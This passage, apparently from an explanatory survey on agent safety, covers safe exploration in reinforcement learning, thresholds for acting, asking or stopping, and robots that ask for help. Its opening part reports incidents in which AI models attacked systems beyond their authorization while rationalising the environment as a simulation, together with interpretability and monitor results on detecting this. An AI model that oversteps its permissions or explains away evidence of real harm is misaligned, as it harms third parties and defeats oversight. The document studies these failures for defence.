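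### What the methods can and cannot establish

Most of these results depend on what a model writes, either in its reasoning or in reply to questions. What it writes may leave out what influenced it, as in the refund experiment, and Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the answers. Language models also did most of the grading, so comparisons between two conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage. Replays start partway through a session in which the model has already misbehaved, so they measure whether it will keep misbehaving, which may differ from whether it would start.

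Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Anthropic used *natural language autoencoders*, which translate that activity into ordinary text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these, or 19 percent, the translation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool compares internal activity with the activity that usually precedes a given word. It found traces of words like "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions when the model was calling its surroundings simulated, against 8.2 percent in a matched comparison.

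These signals could mean that the model had doubts it did not express, but the autoencoders' translations are sometimes fabricated and can be ambiguous. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless, the translations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". That description would fit a model arguing for continuing whether or not the argument was sincere. The evidence from the internal model is slightly better, because signals of this kind appeared in 10 of 210 answers where it carried on and did not appear reliably in answers where it stopped. Anthropic treats all of this as weak support, which seems right, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real.

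### Checks that follow from the incidents

An agent, or the people running it, can ask a copy of the model that has seen neither the plan nor the agent's argument to judge each piece of evidence. The copy should estimate how likely the evidence would be if the resemblance held and how likely if it did not. The agent can then combine these estimates with what it already knows. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reviews sessions after the event, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of actions when it had the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it had only the messages, the actions and their results. In the internal model's session, though, the monitor detected the harm mainly because the model had described it. A reviewer should therefore look at the record both with and without the reasoning.

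Before acting on a system, the agent should also name the person or document that gave permission and confirm that the permission covers that system. Being able to reach the system, or seeing that it has the right name, doesn't establish permission. The maintenance agent's login works on the unknown server, but that doesn't extend the staging team's request to it. Similarly, an open connection didn't make a real company part of Opus 4.7's exercise.

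An agent can guard against explaining away contrary evidence by writing down in advance what would show that the situation is not an exercise, and what it will do in that case. Mythos 5 could have written that if any machine outside the exercise installed its package, the internet was real and it would withdraw the package. That would have made it harder to reinterpret those machines as scripted characters. The condition has to be concrete. In one follow-up answer, Mythos 5 promised to abort if it met identity checks that looked genuine, but it would still be judging what looks genuine with the same bias. Neither team tested whether such conditions help, so their value is still a guess. A related warning sign is a remark that a step will work whether or not the environment is real. Mythos 5 made five such remarks, none while considering a harmful action, and never systematically tested whether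 the environment was real.

Finally, the agent needs a working way to stop without penalty. Operators should test it before the run and offer it as soon as the assigned target disappears, since the internal model was far more likely to use it then than later. They should also repeat the task's limits immediately before any action that could do lasting harm. For the maintenance agent, "I left this directory alone because I could not find out who owns it" must count as an acceptable result.

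## Extending safety step by step in reinforcement learning

In the security incidents, the Claude models went directly from attacking authorized targets to attacking strangers' systems. Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed ways to move gradually from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, with a mathematical limit on how much safety can change at each step. These methods are mostly meant for robots and controllers, where a small change in position or setting usually has a small effect.

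### Turning likeness into a bound

Suppose an agent can measure how safe a state is, and that any value below a threshold is unsafe. The *margin* m(s) is how far the value in state s lies above that threshold. A rover's margin might be the gap between the slope it is on and the steepest slope it can climb. The *Lipschitz assumption* limits how fast the margin can change:

|m(s) − m(s′)| ≤ L × d(s, s′)

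Here d is the distance between two states and L is a constant. The local generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues has the same form.

If the agent measures a margin of 0.6 and L is 2, the margin can't reach zero within a distance of 0.3, so every state closer than that is safe. A state at distance 0.25 has a margin of at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. At distance 0.4, the margin could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.4, so the agent can't tell whether the state is safe. If the measurement may be off, the agent first subtracts the largest possible error from the margin.

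To go further, the agent has to measure again. Suppose it moves from the first state, A, to a state B at distance 0.25. If it assumes that B is as safe as A because the two are similar enough, it will also accept a state C that lies another 0.25 beyond B. But C is 0.5 away from A, and its margin could be as low as −0.4. The assumption fails because "similar enough" is not transitive. Predicate creep among medical devices arises in the same way. If the agent relies only on what it already knows about B, that its margin is at least 0.1, it can go just 0.05 further, which takes it to the original limit of 0.3 from A. If it measures B and finds a margin of 0.55, it can safely go another 0.275, which is far enough to reach C.

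The maintenance agent's record is a poor basis for this method. A harmless deletion shows that the margin was at least zero, but not how large it was. Without a margin known to be positive, the method can't certify any state beyond the one already tested, so 300 harmless deletions would not certify a 301st directory, however similar it is to the others.

### Gaussian processes

A Lipschitz bound relies on one measurement at a time, while a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, combines all the measurements. Its *kernel* is a formula for how strongly the values in two states are correlated, so it acts as a similarity measure. After each measurement, the process gives every state an expected margin and a standard deviation.

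Suppose that before any measurement, each margin has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent then measures a margin of exactly 2 in state A. If the kernel gives state B a correlation of 0.9 with A, the expected margin of B is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Two standard deviations below the expected margin is 0.93, which is still positive, so the agent can treat B as safe. With a correlation of 0.6, the same lower bound is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the agent should not enter B yet.

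Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combined the two ideas in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best of many options while trying only those it has certified as safe. It starts from a few options that somebody knows to be safe, and repeats three steps:

1. It calculates a cautious lower limit on the value of each certified option, and uses the Lipschitz bound to certify their neighbours.
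2. It finds the certified options that might be the best, and those that might allow it to certify more.
3. It tries the most uncertain of these and updates the Gaussian process.

If the assumptions hold, then with high probability SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and finds one nearly as good as the best it can reach. It can't reach a safe region beyond an unsafe gap if the gap is too wide for the bound to establish that the region is safe.

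Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings, where a film counted as unsafe if the user rated it below the average of all ratings. For one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back* and stayed above the threshold. A standard method with no safety limit suggested a film below the threshold on its fourth try. The team also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt explored much of the safe range, while the standard method soon chose unsafe settings. In the film test, SafeOpt made rare unsafe recommendations, which hardly matter for films, but similar errors might matter when an agent is deciding what to delete.

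*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt also spends effort certifying as safe options already known to be inferior. The paper's method expands the safe set only towards options that might be the best.

### The need for a way back

SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but a robot has to travel between states and may get stuck. Turchetta and colleagues therefore let their agent enter a new state only if the Lipschitz bound or Gaussian process certifies that state as safe, the agent can get there from a state already considered safe, and there is a safe route back.

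The algorithm was tested on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. A version that checked for a way back but not for safe slopes crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The full algorithm explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the return requirement to systems with more complicated motion, and uses a Lipschitz bound to enlarge the area the agent can certify as safe.

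These results come with weaker guarantees than the theory offers. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration, and they chose a less cautious setting than their theorem requires. This setting is meant to make each step safe with high probability, rather than the whole journey.

The maintenance agent has a way back if it can restore what it deletes. If a compiler can recreate a directory's contents, the agent can return to something very close to the earlier state. If the directory holds the only copy of an engineer's test results, the agent can't restore them, and this rule would forbid the deletion however safe it looked. The agent could still move the directory to a holding folder.

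### Treating distance from known cases as risk

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used a case base instead of a Gaussian process. Their risk function has only two values:

risk(s) = 0 if the nearest stored case is closer than θ, and 1 otherwise

The threshold θ is the average distance between successive states when a safe but mediocre controller does the task. In a known state, the agent repeats the action from the nearest case, with a little random variation to look for improvements. In an unknown state, it hands control to the safe controller. It stores what it learns only from attempts that went nearly as well as the best so far.

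The agent needs the backup controller. When García and Fernández stored everything the controller did in 100 simulated helicopter flights, about 600,000 cases, an agent that copied the nearest case kept crashing. They suggest that small copying errors added up and took the helicopter into states that no stored case covered. When the agent could use the controller in unknown states during training, it learned to imitate the controller with a limit of about 50,000 stored cases.

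In a simulated parking task, the amount of random variation determined how much risk the agent took. With very small variations, the car never hit anything, but its parking hardly improved. With variations a hundred times larger, it earned the most reward but averaged 79 collisions in 500 attempts. Even larger variations led to more collisions and less reward.

Distance also did not reflect a change in the car itself. When García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the steering and turned off the agent's own variations, the same case base that had previously led to no collisions led to repeated ones. The agent's description of a state included the car's position and angle but not how reliably it steered, so a state could count as known even though the stored action no longer had the same effect. A maintenance agent could have a similar problem if a routine software update changed what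 its delete command does.

### Practising on an analogous case

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) describes a method that lets an agent learn about a dangerous action by practising a similar one where mistakes are harmless. The paper's example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Someone preparing for such a walk would first practise on a similar wire a few feet off the ground.

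Their method, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), needs two things from its designer. The first is a function α that matches the possible results of one action with the corresponding results of another. The second is a number Δ that limits how much the probabilities of those results differ. Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and put a tilde on the other state and action. The requirement is

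Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ((s, a), (s̃, ã))

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For the tightrope, a state records which rope the walker is on and how far along it. Without α, the two ropes would look completely different, because a step on the practice rope never ends on the real one, and the sum would take its maximum value of 2. Once α matches each position on one rope with the same position on the other, the sum is 0 if the ropes behave identically. If a step succeeds 95 percent of the time on the practice rope but 93 percent on the windier real one, and the only other result is a fall, the sum is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

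ASE uses the analogy to predict what an action will do, not how bad the result would be. It assumes that the agent already knows a fall from the real rope is deadly. This separation explains part of what went wrong in the security incidents. An attack may work in exactly the same way on a machine whose owner has consented and on a stranger's machine, so Δ could be 0 for the two actions even though only one is acceptable.

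### How the safe set grows

ASE starts with a set of actions that are safe in particular states, and enlarges it as follows.

1. The agent practises inside the safe set and counts the results. From these counts it estimates the probability of each result, with a limit on the total error.
2. It transfers the estimate to a similar action it has not tried, and adds Δ to the error limit.
3. It uses the estimate to work out every state the untried action could lead to. This requires a known number τ such that any result that can happen at all has a probability of at least τ.
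4. It discards untried actions that it can't reach, that have no route back, or that might lead somewhere it has not certified. It repeats these checks until there is nothing more to discard, and then adds the remaining actions to the safe set.

Suppose τ is 0.2, the error limit from practice is 0.04 and Δ is 0.05. The transferred error limit is then 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. If the estimate gives a result a probability of zero, that result's true probability is at most 0.09. Every possible result has a probability of at least 0.2, so the agent can rule this one out. ASE accepts an estimate for ruling out results when its error limit is below τ/2, which is 0.1 here.

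The agent plans a route to its goal using optimistic guesses, finds the first actions on the route that it hasn't certified as safe, and practises only actions similar to those or to the steps needed to get back.

### What the theorem guarantees

Roderick and colleagues prove that the agent has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never taking a dangerous action, however long it runs, for a δ the designer chooses. They also prove a limit on the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. A safety guarantee for the whole run is much stronger than one for each step, because an agent with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at each step has about a 63 percent chance of disaster within 10,000 steps.

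The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The table restates them for the maintenance agent.

| Assumption | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| The agent knows the immediate reward of every action, including which ones are directly harmful | It knows which losses count as harm |
| α and Δ are correct | Nobody has overlooked a difference between servers that changes what a deletion does |
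| The agent starts with a safe set in which it can move freely | It has servers where it can practise and undo its work |
| It can get from there to every other safe action, and back again, without harm | It can restore whatever it deletes |
| Travelling between safe states does not take too many steps | It can set up a practice case fairly quickly |
| Every possible result has a probability of at least τ, which the agent knows | There are no one-in-a-million losses |
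| For each new safe action, every uncertified step on the way back resembles a certified action, with Δ at most τ/4 | It has practised something close to each step of a restoration |

Rare outcomes are the hardest to deal with. The error limit after n tries of an action is

√(2 [ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ_T] / n)

where |S| is the number of states and δ_T is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong. With 100 states, δ_T = 0.001, τ = 0.2 and a perfect analogy, the agent needs about 15,000 tries of a single action. If a deletion does harm once in 10,000 times, τ can be no more than 0.0001, and the agent needs about 60 billion. A designer who knew more about the possible results could manage with far fewer, but the formula shows how expensive it is to rule out rare harm by practice alone.

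### What the experiments tested

Roderick and colleagues ran ASE in two small simulated worlds. One was a grid with five islands separated by strips of dangerous squares. The agent could jump over a strip, but its moves slipped to one side 60 percent of the time. The other was a platform game with three islands. The first island had areas of sand, ice and concrete, which affected how high the agent could jump, and the agent could reach the next island only by jumping from concrete. Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with three methods that had no safety limit: MBIE, which follows optimistic estimates; R-Max, which gives little-tried actions the highest possible value; and ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random. The table gives the average number of unsafe states each method reached.

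| Method | Grid world | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

ASE stayed safe because it restricted the agent to actions it had certified as safe. The analogies alone were not enough, since the unsafe methods used them too. With the same restriction added, R-Max and ε-greedy also reached no unsafe states, but they took many more poor steps than ASE before settling on a good policy.

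The result shows that the algorithm works when its analogies are correct. It doesn't show whether anyone could find correct analogies in a less tidy world, because the researchers built both worlds and wrote the similarity functions by hand. In the platform game, they set Δ to 0 for the same action on the same type of surface and to 1 for different surfaces, which required knowing that the surface mattered. If Δ had left out the surface, an agent could have learned a high jump on concrete and expected the same on ice, where half of all jumps are lower.

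### Measuring likeness by consequences

*Bisimulation distance* compares states by what happens after each action, not by how they look. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2004, point out that this is too strict to be useful. If one state leads to a reward 10 percent of the time and another 11 percent, they are not bisimilar, although they are nearly the same for practical purposes. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. In a common version, it satisfies

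d(s, t) = maxₐ ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) )

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ, a number below 1, discounts what comes later. The next-state probabilities of s can be turned into those of t by moving probability between states. W is the smallest possible total when each amount moved is multiplied by the distance d between the two states. Because d appears in its own definition, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge.

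Suppose losing a needed file has a reward of −100 and everything else has a reward of 0. Deleting directory A loses a needed file 1 percent of the time, deleting directory B loses one 40 percent of the time, and reading either directory does no harm. To make the results of deleting A match those of deleting B, the program has to move 39 percent of the probability across a distance of 100. With γ = 0.9, the distance between A and B is 0.9 × 39 = 35.1, even if their names, sizes and dates are identical. A directory C with a different name but the same 1 percent risk is at distance 0 from A, because a name affects this distance only if it affects what happens.

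This measure also fixes the Lipschitz constant L at 1. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates a result of Ferns and colleagues that the best achievable values of two states differ by no more than the distance between them. The same bound holds for the value of taking any one action and then acting as well as possible. If the reward records only harm, this is close to the bound an agent needs.

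Calculating the distance requires the rewards and next-state probabilities of both states. If the maintenance agent knew the chance that deleting the directory on the unknown server would do harm, it wouldn't need a source case. The distance also takes the maximum over all actions, so two directories can be far apart because deleting them has different effects, even when the agent only wants to read them. The computation needed for an exact result grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states.

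Bisimulation distance is therefore most useful as a standard for judging other similarity measures. Developers can calculate it in a simulator, where they know the probabilities, and use it to check whether an embedding puts states with similar consequences close together.

### Transfer from a simulator or another task

An agent that learns in a simulator has to compare states in two different worlds, and researchers have extended bisimulation distance to such comparisons. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) combines the states of both worlds into one system and uses the distance between their starting states as the distance between the worlds. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a distance between individual states of different worlds.

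Even a small difference between the worlds can matter over a long task. Roderick and colleagues prove a bound for two worlds with the same rewards, each between 0 and 1. If the next-state probabilities of every action differ by at most β in total, the total reward of the same policy over H steps differs by at most βH². For β = 0.01 and 10 steps, the difference is at most 1 out of a possible 10. For 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is already the largest possible difference. This is a worst case, and real differences may partly cancel out, but it suggests that an agent should rely on a simulator for short stretches and compare its predictions with reality in between.

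When some states are forbidden, the proof also requires that the same next states be possible in both worlds. A simulator that leaves out one kind of accident breaks this condition, even if it is otherwise accurate. For example, an agent could delete directories in a simulated company for years without harm if the simulation left out a Sunday job that needs them.

Recent results show modest benefits and some failures. In the 2026 tests described earlier, the driving agent XMind's simulated cases helped slightly in most recordings of real traffic but did slight harm in the most extreme events. SAFECAST's more varied training data improved its robot failure detector, but on one robot model the detector still did worse than always predicting failure. In both studies, transfer was least reliable where a safety measure was most needed, and neither gave a guarantee like ASE's.

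### Who supplies the similarity function

All of these safety guarantees depend on a similarity function that someone has supplied. García and Fernández used straight-line distance and did not study how to learn a better function. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that SafeOpt assumes the Lipschitz constant is known. If the constant used is too low, the guarantee fails. In the example with a margin of 0.6, an agent that assumed L was 1 when it was actually 2 would accept a state at distance 0.5, whose true margin could be −0.4.

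Some researchers have removed the constant. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version of SafeOpt for small flying robots that uses only the Gaussian process to certify settings as safe, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also does without the constant. The designer then has one less value to guess, but the kernel still determines which states count as similar. If the kernel is set up as if safety varies more smoothly than it really does, the agent will be too confident about states it hasn't tried.

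An agent could also estimate the constant or the kernel from data. It could use the steepest change it has measured as its estimate of L, but it has measured only safe places. A rover that has stayed on a plain will find gentle slopes everywhere and underestimate how sharply the ground drops at the edge of a crater. The maintenance agent's record has the same weakness because it contains no harmful deletions.

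Sui and colleagues avoided this problem in their film test by learning the similarities between films from other users' ratings, which included plenty of low ones. Developers could similarly learn the similarities between deletions from many companies' incident reports. Researchers also train networks to place states with similar consequences close together, and *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) is a large-scale study of such learned distances in environments with distracting details. A learned distance can ignore irrelevant differences in appearance, but it is an estimate, so a proof that assumes a correct distance may not hold for it.

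One defense of these methods is that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, since an agent without any can't take even a safe first step. Another is that people can test an explicit similarity function, unlike a vague sense of familiarity. If developers find two states whose margins differ by more than L times the distance between them, either the distance measure or the constant L is wrong.

For the maintenance agent, safety can change abruptly when the owner changes, so a distance measure that varies smoothly across owners would be a mistake. Its designers could follow the platform game, where the similarity function treated different surfaces as unlike even when they were close together. The agent would then extend its trust in small steps only among directories with the same owner and the same rules for keeping files. Until it finds out who owns the directory on the unknown server, the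 agent has no safe case to start from.

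## Choosing whether to act, test, ask or stop

The maintenance agent still has to decide what to do with the directory on the unknown server. It can delete the directory, find out more, ask somebody, or leave it alone. The best choice depends on how likely the deletion is to do harm and on the downsides of each option.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that the deletion does harm, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of asking a mentor. If the mentor always answers correctly, asking costs c, while acting alone costs p × H on average. The agent should therefore act alone only if

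p < c/H

If a question takes 5 minutes of somebody's time and replacing lost files would take 10,000 minutes (about four weeks of full-time work), the threshold is 5/10,000, or 0.05 percent. By the 3/n rule, the agent would need a record of about 6,000 comparable, independent, harmless deletions to support a figure that low from the record alone. It would need about 2,000 if it started from a uniform prior and used its average estimate of the harm rate instead of the 95 percent upper bound. It has 300, none on this server. Knowing why a deletion is safe can justify an equally low figure with far fewer past deletions. If the agent's own team owns the directory and the agent has just rebuilt the contents from source code, p may well be below 0.05 percent.

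Leaving one old directory on a half-empty disk does almost no harm, so stopping is better than asking a question that takes five minutes. If the disk is about to fill up and halt the company's builds, the question is worth asking.

### Making the action reversible

A reversible step reduces the harm from being wrong. Suppose the agent can move the directory to a holding folder in 1 minute, and putting it back after a complaint takes 60 minutes, including the disruption. If p is the chance of having to put it back, the average time lost is 1 + 60p minutes. That is less than the 5 minutes a question takes if p is below about 6.7 percent, and about 45 comparable cases without a problem would support an estimate that low. Moving the directory also loses less time on average than deleting it outright, unless p is below about 0.01 percent.

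This works only if the agent can restore the files. If one restoration in a hundred fails and the files are lost, the average loss from a wrong move rises from 60 minutes to about 159, and the threshold falls to 2.5 percent. In the PocketOS incident, the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. An agent should test a backup by restoring something from it before relying on it.

Akewar and Ranjan give sending a message and exposing a secret as examples of actions that can't be undone, and require the agent to establish beforehand that such actions are safe. With a change to a file, however, the agent can stage the change and inspect the result before making it final.

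### When a test is worth more than a question

Suppose a test takes k minutes. With probability s it clears the deletion, leaving a smaller probability of harm p′, and otherwise the agent asks the mentor. Testing first is cheaper than asking straight away if

k < s × (c − p′ × H)

A test has value only if some result would change what the agent does. If looking up the owner clears 80 percent of directories and leaves a 0.01 percent chance of harm in those, the lookup is worth up to 0.8 × (5 − 1) = 3.2 minutes, and it probably takes a few seconds. If it left a 0.1 percent chance, the expression in brackets would be negative, so the agent would still have to ask and the lookup would be worth nothing.

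A dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it, is a good test for some mistakes, such as pointing the command at the wrong volume. But it would not show the agent that a job needs the files on Sunday.

### Acting only if every plausible reading is safe

Akewar and Ranjan's SafeCommit method has the agent list different interpretations of its evidence, such as "this directory is disposable" and "another team now uses it". It drops interpretations that contradict firm evidence or fit the evidence too poorly. The agent may act only if the action is safe under every remaining interpretation.

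If no action qualifies, the agent chooses a test. It estimates how much weight each test would remove, on average, from the readings that make an action unsafe, and divides that by the effort the test requires. For example, checking who owns a directory and whether its path points to another location can show whether the directory is still disposable. Asking the user "are you sure?" may not settle anything. If no test is worth running, the agent waits when new evidence is on its way, refers the matter to someone else when it lacks permission, and stops when no action looks acceptable.

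In their simulator, tests removed most of the cost of caution. The table shows percentages of episodes and the average number of tests.

| Rule | Unsafe action | Task completed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-supported reading | 41.2 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Check one reading at random, then act | 4.8 | 95.2 | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without tests | 2.5 | 44.7 | 0 |
| SafeCommit with up to two tests | 2.6 | 97.4 | 0.55 |

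Most of the improvement came from running any check, since even a random one cut unsafe actions to 4.8 percent. Choosing the check well roughly halved the remaining unsafe actions. However, the simulator made the task easy, because each episode had only three to six readings and the tests always gave the right answer.

The method also comes with a bound:

P(unsafe action) ≤ α + β

Here α is the chance that the agent wrongly drops the true reading, and β is the chance that the true reading was never on the list. A designer can control α by calibrating on past cases, but calibration does not reduce β. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true reading off the list in about 10 percent of episodes, the agent acted unsafely in 10.1 percent. For example, a maintenance agent that never considers the Sunday job will judge the deletion safe under every reading on its list.

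The experiment set α at 5 percent, a hundred times the 0.05 percent threshold for the maintenance agent's deletion. Using that threshold would require at least 1,999 calibration cases where the truth is known. The bound also covers only one decision, so the total risk grows as the agent makes more decisions.

### Asking when no past case is close enough

Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that starts with no record and learns only from a mentor's answers. Under their local generalization assumption, if the agent follows advice the mentor gave in another state, the chance of catastrophe is at most L × distance higher than if it did what the mentor would do in the present state. At each step, the agent does the following:

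1. A learning program that tries to predict the mentor proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a set distance ε, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks the mentor at random now and then, to keep training the learning program. In step 2, the agent ignores stored states where the mentor chose a different action from the one proposed. For example, if the program proposes deleting a directory, a very similar directory that the mentor chose to keep does not count as support.

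When the agent acts alone, the mentor has recommended the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one. Even if the action is wrong, it adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. If the learning program makes at most R wrong predictions, the total added risk is at most LεR.

A smaller ε makes the agent safer but means more questions, because its stored states have to cover the space more finely. Covering a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.1 takes about 10 states, while covering a ten-dimensional cube takes about 10 billion. Plaut and colleagues choose ε so that, over T steps with states described by n numbers, the bounds grow and shrink as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

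questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

added chance of catastrophe: T^(−1/(2n+2))

The second expression is also the share of steps on which the agent asks.

| Steps | Questions in one dimension | Questions in ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 6,600 (66%) |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 (3%) | 534,000 (53%) |

The agent soon manages mostly on its own in one dimension, but in ten dimensions it would need 10²² steps before it asked only 10% of the time, and language model embeddings have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an agent that started with a set of stored cases could ask far fewer questions. The result still matters because it proves that an agent can become steadily more independent without trying dangerous actions to see what happens, even in a world with unlimited states and irreparable errors.

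### Why the agent needs an assumption like this

If similar states could differ in safety by any amount, any departure from the mentor's choice could make catastrophe certain, so the agent would have to predict the mentor perfectly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can't do this without asking too many questions, even if the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

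Local generalization is provably not enough by itself. In the proof, each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but which one is safe follows no pattern from section to section. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges, so the risk never changes fast enough to violate local generalization.

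Suppose the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. Its questions cover at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, and it will be wrong about 450,000 times. With L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of avoiding one. A mentor who knew every section would be certain to avoid it.

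The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's choices to follow a pattern that the agent can learn from a limited number of examples. This might not be true in a company where every team has its own unwritten habits about which files to keep.

### Whether noticing unfamiliar states is enough

Plaut and colleagues argue that the agent needs neither the full distance measure, which we may not know for file servers, nor the value of L. It only has to tell whether the nearest relevant case is close, which they regard as a matter of noticing that a state is unfamiliar.

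This requirement is weaker, but current detectors do not meet it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on perfect distances, which they compare to a perfect OOD detector, and that building such a detector is still an open problem. Even the near-perfect detector imagined earlier missed 5 unfamiliar situations in 10,000, and the theorem does not bound the harm in those five.

An agent can also mistake an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one without noticing. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, for example when an agent takes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. A rule to ask when in doubt won't help an agent that has no doubts. A fixed rule is more reliable in this case, so the maintenance agent can treat every directory as unfamiliar until it has confirmed the owner.

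### Robots that ask when several actions remain

Robotics researchers have built rules for when to ask for help that work without a distance measure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability.

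The researchers first run the model on about 400 scenarios where they know the right step, then choose a cut-off low enough that the right step's probability is above it in, say, 85 percent of them. The robot keeps every option above the cut-off, acts if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if there are several. With a cut-off of 0.2, it would ask when the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, but would choose the plastic bowl itself when they had 0.9 and 0.05.

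If new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and the person answers correctly, the robot will choose correctly at least as often as the target requires. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest probability given to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the statistical assumption behind the guarantee is less plausible when steps depend on one another.

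Meeting the guarantee can require many questions. A robot arm sorting toy food had a 75 percent success target and completed 74 percent of tasks, compared with 38 percent without help. It asked for help on 58 percent of steps and in 92 percent of trials. A robot with a weaker language model needs more help to reach the same target. In a kitchen test with an 85 percent target, the robot needed help in 67 percent of cases with PaLM-2L and 86 percent with GPT-3.5. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the model can substantially reduce the number of questions while keeping the guarantee.

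Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that the earlier method assumes the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes it in words. A second model compares these descriptions with the instruction and may answer "none of the above". If several results remain plausible, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over the controls.

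The second model did better when it first listed what the user might mean. In one example, the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten movements would put it in the right-hand hole. A model that looks only at these movements tends to approve one, but it is more likely to answer "none of the above" if it first considers that the user may be left-handed. Telling the model to reason step by step instead often made it find almost every instruction ambiguous, so it asked nearly every time.

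When the robot used Yuan and colleagues' method of asking questions, people had to intervene for about 5 to 6 percent of the length of a task. The figure was 6 to 20 percent when people watched the robot and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16 to 27 percent when the robot asked for help because several networks disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of intervention, which favours their method. Asking questions also raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but with 20 trials per condition that is a difference of three trials.

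These rules have two weaknesses for the maintenance agent. They depend on how many options remain, not on how bad a wrong choice would be, so the robot treats a choice between two brands of soda the same as a choice between two bowls, one of which could start a fire. Their targets also allow an error in 15 to 25 percent of tasks, which may be fine for sorting toy food but is hundreds of times the 0.05 percent threshold for the deletion.

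### Stopping when nobody can answer

An agent that runs overnight may have no one to ask. When no person is available, Anthropic stops its coding agent if an automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Agents seldom stop unprompted. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as giving a delivery worker access to a house when the name on the request could match more than one person. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows four of the models with and without the stricter instruction.

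| | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8 |

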